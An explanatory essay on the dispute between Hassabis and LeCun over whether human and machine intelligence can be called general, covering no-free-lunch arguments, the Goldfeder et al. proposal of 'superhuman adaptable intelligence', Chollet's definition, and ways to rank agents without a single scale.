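Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to act well across all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he holds that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines and therefore extremely general.

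Running a program that someone supplies is a different ability from finding a program that fits the data. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and a person with enough paper and patience can do the same by hand, so this part of the claim is plausible. But a home computer from the 1980s could also do this if someone kept adding memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

More resources do not fully make up for this difference. For every computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. If brains are computable systems, no person could learn everything computable from examples alone, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis's definition works only if "learning" includes following instructions from someone who already knows the answer.

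Goldfeder and colleagues, whose 2026 paper LeCun co-wrote, reply that in practice finite memory, time and attention restrict brains to a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if brains are approximately Turing-complete. For example, someone who carries out one simple step a second needs almost 32 years to finish a billion steps, while a laptop needs about a second.

### LeCun's count of visual functions

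To show how small the sliver is, LeCun compared the number of possible visual tasks with the number that a brain could perform.

1. About a million nerve fibres lead from an eye to the brain. If each is either on or off, the brain receives one of 2^1,000,000 possible inputs.
2. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks.
3. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At 32 bits each, they hold 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits.
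4. The synapses therefore have at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings, and the brain can compute at most that many functions.

The exponent in step 2 has 301,030 digits, and the one in step 4 has 16. LeCun concludes that people are ridiculously specialised.

He made a similar argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The transcript gives the number of visual functions as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of inputs. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000).

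The figures for the brain are rough and leave out the wiring. Recording where each synapse leads, as well as its strength, would slightly more than double the number of bits. Corrections of this size don't matter, because the other exponent has 301,030 digits.

### What the count measures

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but the same conclusion holds for every physical system. To store the answer tables of all functions on n yes-or-no inputs, a system needs at least 2ⁿ bits of memory. The table shows how few inputs it takes for three systems to run out of memory.

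| System | Memory, at 32 bits per part | Inputs at which some functions no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| A roundworm with 7,000 synapses | 224,000 bits | 18 |
| A human brain with 100 trillion synapses | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 52 |
| The observable universe, with 10⁸⁰ atoms | 3.2 × 10⁸¹ bits | 271 |

Even a computer made of every atom in the observable universe could not represent all the yes-or-no functions of a black-and-white picture 17 pixels square, which has only 289 inputs. The share of all functions on a million inputs that a person can compute is practically zero, as is the share that a worm can compute.

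Comparing the exponents instead would measure only memory. The person would be far ahead of the worm, but 40 large hard drives would count as more general than any human being, since the brain's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 400 terabytes, would fit on 20 of them.

The functions that people miss are also nearly all patternless. At most about 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions have a description that fits into 400 terabytes, and the rest have no description that short. By the counting argument, nearly all of the rest are Kolmogorov-random, so no learner of any practical size could do noticeably better on them than random guessing.

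In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun acknowledges that almost everything counts as random under any measure of complexity. He compares this to a gas. A few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, are enough for useful predictions, and physicists treat everything they don't know about the molecules as entropy. In the AI Podcast interview, he adds that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive.

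Such hidden structure would be a real human limitation, but few of the missing functions can have it, because structure that helps a small predictor also makes an answer table compressible, even if people can't see the structure. The important question is how many of the functions with short programs people can learn, which LeCun's count doesn't measure.

### Scrambled eyes, chess and echolocation

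LeCun has a better argument in the same interview. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the million fibres in a random order. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours. This suits vision because neighbouring points in an image tend to belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive at distant places in the cortex, and LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

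Unlike a patternless function, a scrambled version of an ordinary visual task has a short program, because a list that puts a million fibres back in order takes only about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Every task has about 2^18,500,000 such versions, and a learner with no built-in preference for neighbouring inputs would find them all equally hard. If LeCun is right about the child (nobody has done the experiment), human vision is specialised for only some simple functions. However, scrambled scenes hardly ever occur, so if tasks are weighted by how often they occur, failing at scrambled ones would barely lower a person's score.

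The other examples come from ordinary life. A $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and LeCun explains that people lack the memory and speed to search through many possible lines of play. He also mentions calculating logarithms and solving integrals. In February 2026 he added route planning, in an answer quoted in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Goldfeder and colleagues add echolocation, at which bats are far better than people.

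Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, the leading human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play much better are not particularly hard to write. Whether he is good depends on the baseline he is compared with. He would almost always beat an opponent who chose legal moves at random, so chess adds to his generality if the baseline is a random player. Compared with the best programs, he does badly. Calling either result objective would require a reason to prefer its baseline, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not give one.

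Whether echolocation counts as a human ability depends on which resources the definition allows. Some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues, though much less precisely than bats, and people with sonar can map the sea floor. The Decoder reports that Hassabis finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. But these inventions took many people and generations, so they are better evidence about the intelligence of humankind than about that of any one brain.

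Chess also counts against LeCun's remark that people are general over the problems they can imagine. People invented the game and can state its rules exactly, but they still play it badly, and there are many other problems they can describe but cannot solve.

Apart from the patternless functions, LeCun's argument is that human abilities are uneven. Hassabis does not deny this, which means much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika that he rejects the word but has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

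### Working in one universe

A common reply to arguments from the no-free-lunch theorems is that an agent only needs to do well in our universe. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that a learner must do worse than chance on some possible sequences, but that these may be random or designed to trick it. Our universe has laws, and an agent that exploits them can accept bad results in universes that lack them.

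This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems rule out AGI. It also answers LeCun's count, because a random answer table on a million inputs is too long to exist in our universe. It does not apply to chess or route planning, which are problems in our universe. It does not provide a weighting either, since our universe contains both lost-luggage claims and emergencies at power stations, and people disagree about how much each should count.

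AISafety.info also reports the researcher David Dalrymple's remark that demanding good results in the worst case makes problem-solving too easy. If nothing is known about where a solution lies, trying every possibility in turn is as good as any other method. Complete specialisation can be easy too, as with a program for noughts and crosses. On this view, the hard and important problems of AI lie between these extremes, and it is most important for a definition of generality to distinguish between agents there.

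### The case against the term AGI

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv published their paper in February 2026, two months after the exchange with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by scope and also by whether they require an AI to do tasks straight away or to be able to learn them. A useful definition, in their view, must meet three criteria:

- Feasible: something could in theory satisfy it.
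- Internally consistent: if it claims to be general, it really is.
- Assessable: there is a clear way to measure progress towards it.

They find that all the leading definitions fail.

| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Doing pretty much any human cognitive task (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
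| Acquiring skills efficiently (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
| Doing a wide range of tasks at human level or better (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot provide direct skill at so many tasks |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | The range includes every computable environment |
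| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | The set of benchmarks would never stop growing |

OpenAI's wording appears twice in the paper's list of definitions. In the other entry, it is attributed to Morris and colleagues and labelled "not consistent" because economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks. The paper does note that it gives only one failure for each definition, though some fail in more than one way.

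No definition of AGI could meet both of the first two criteria. A definition that covers all tasks is not feasible, because nothing can satisfy it, and one that covers only some tasks is not consistent, because it is not general. This conclusion depends on reading "general" as "universal", which is the confusion that Hassabis complained about. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness, and its name is not inconsistent just because it sends some patients elsewhere.

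Goldfeder and colleagues also judge Legg and Hutter's definition too quickly. The formula scores agents on a scale, and an agent can have a place on that scale without doing well in every environment. They would be right if the definition required a high score in every environment.

The paper has had few published replies. An article in Machine Learning Times, first published by Forbes, describes it as a much-needed change of direction for the industry. In March 2026, a blogger agreed with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is not general but disagreed with their conclusions about specialisation.

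### Adapting quickly to important tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly the AI acquires new skills.

The no-free-lunch theorems are about learning, so they still apply when the emphasis shifts from doing to learning. If every function counted equally, no agent would adapt to new tasks better than any other. SAI avoids this only because it is restricted to human tasks and useful ones. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "utility". They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument.

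But the choice affects the measurement. Suppose that two agents need these numbers of hours to overtake human experts (the figures are invented):

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Sorting parcels | 40 hours | 10 hours |

If both tasks count equally, A takes 21 hours on average and B takes 10, so B adapts faster. If translation has 80% of the weight, A takes 9.6 hours and B still takes 10, so A adapts faster. Even with equal weights, averaging speeds instead of times gives A 0.26 skills per hour and B 0.1, so A again adapts faster. SAI therefore needs a weighting and a rule for averaging, just as AGI did.

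Chollet's definition, the one most like SAI, has a place for the weighting. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (priors), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

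Suppose two systems reach the same level at the same game, and the value and the difficulty are both 1. If one system's priors and experience add up to 2 units and the other's to 20, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.05. A system therefore scores higher when it reaches the same skill from fewer priors and less experience. Built-in skill adds nothing to the score, and neither do situations so close to the training examples that they need no generalising.

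Whoever uses the formula has to supply the value of each task, which serves as its weight. Goldfeder and colleagues differ from Chollet mainly in refusing to call the result general and in rejecting human intelligence as the benchmark. They worry that human benchmarks would lead researchers to neglect tasks that people cannot do. This is a fair criticism of Chollet's choice of scope, but it gives no way to decide which other tasks to include.

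### More general than a chimpanzee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, asks the more modest question of whether people are more general than chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have no instinct for either, but they can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. They have also learned relativity and built space probes, with brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky defines general intelligence as whatever explains this difference between people and chimpanzees, which doesn't require an absolute scale of generality.

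Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of generality with a hash function, which turns any string into a short code that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes its code. A tiny program that contains the string can output it, but a superintelligence that cannot look inside the program could probably never find it. So no agent is best at everything. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that nothing important separates people from chimpanzees.

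His explanation is that tasks that look different often share parts. Driving a blue car takes almost exactly the same abilities as driving a red one. Less obviously, forging iron and fighting with a spear both require planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen. A brain that improves at these shared parts improves at many tasks at once. This weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite energy, because effort spent on a shared part does not have to be divided among the tasks that use it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and do harm when they compete.

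In his 2014 forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether a generalist might be very weak compared with a specialist. A commenter replies that people specialised in chemical engineering and programming long before evolution produced any animal with a built-in talent for them, which would be surprising if general minds made poor specialists. Armstrong answers that people still rank low on every measure that is not built around humans, and that they needed a long time and a whole society to accumulate their abilities. The commenter has the stronger argument about specialists. People rank low partly because Armstrong's measures include problems like predicting a random complicated Turing machine, which, as the commenter notes, nothing with limited computing power could do.

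### Ranking agents without a scale

The comparison with chimpanzees can be made exact. Agent A is at least as general as agent B if A does at least as well as B on every problem in the agreed set, and it is more general if it also does better on at least one. This definition needs no weights, because if A does at least as well as B on every problem, its weighted average is at least as high whatever the weights.

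This definition still needs a set of problems. Over all possible functions, any learner that beats another on one function loses to it on a matching function, so neither is more general than the other. Even over everyday problems the condition is very strict, because a learner fails it by doing worse on a single problem. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu became famous for remembering the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than untrained students. If the set includes that task, people are not more general than chimpanzees by this definition.

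A looser rule allows a few exceptions. Suppose a person beats a chimpanzee by 30 points on 990 problems and loses by 30 points on the other ten. The person has the higher average under every weighting that gives those ten problems less than half of the total weight. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the weights and still agree on this ranking, which is probably why the claim about chimpanzees seems obvious to people who have no definition of general intelligence. The two people still have to agree roughly on what counts as one problem, since someone could split the memory task into thousands of problems.

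The looser rule stops working when each agent has large advantages of its own. In his post, Armstrong imagines minds with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100. He gives three examples, and no two of them can be ranked by the strict rule, because each is better than each of the others at something. Here are their averages under three weightings:

| Social, spatial, scientific | Equal weights | Weights of 5%, 80%, 15% | Weights of 5%, 5%, 90% |
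|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 15 | 17.75 | 6.5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 36.7 | 9.75 | 9.75 |

Each mind comes first once. Armstrong multiplies the three scores to estimate each mind's power, which gives 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided mind ranks first by that measure, but the evenly balanced one would rank first if we compared their lowest scores.

Comparisons between people and AI systems are often like this. Goldfeder and colleagues picture the tasks that people can do and the tasks that AI can do as overlapping regions, neither containing the other. As long as that is accurate, neither people nor AI are more general by the strict rule, and anyone ranking them has to decide how much the tasks outside the overlap matter.
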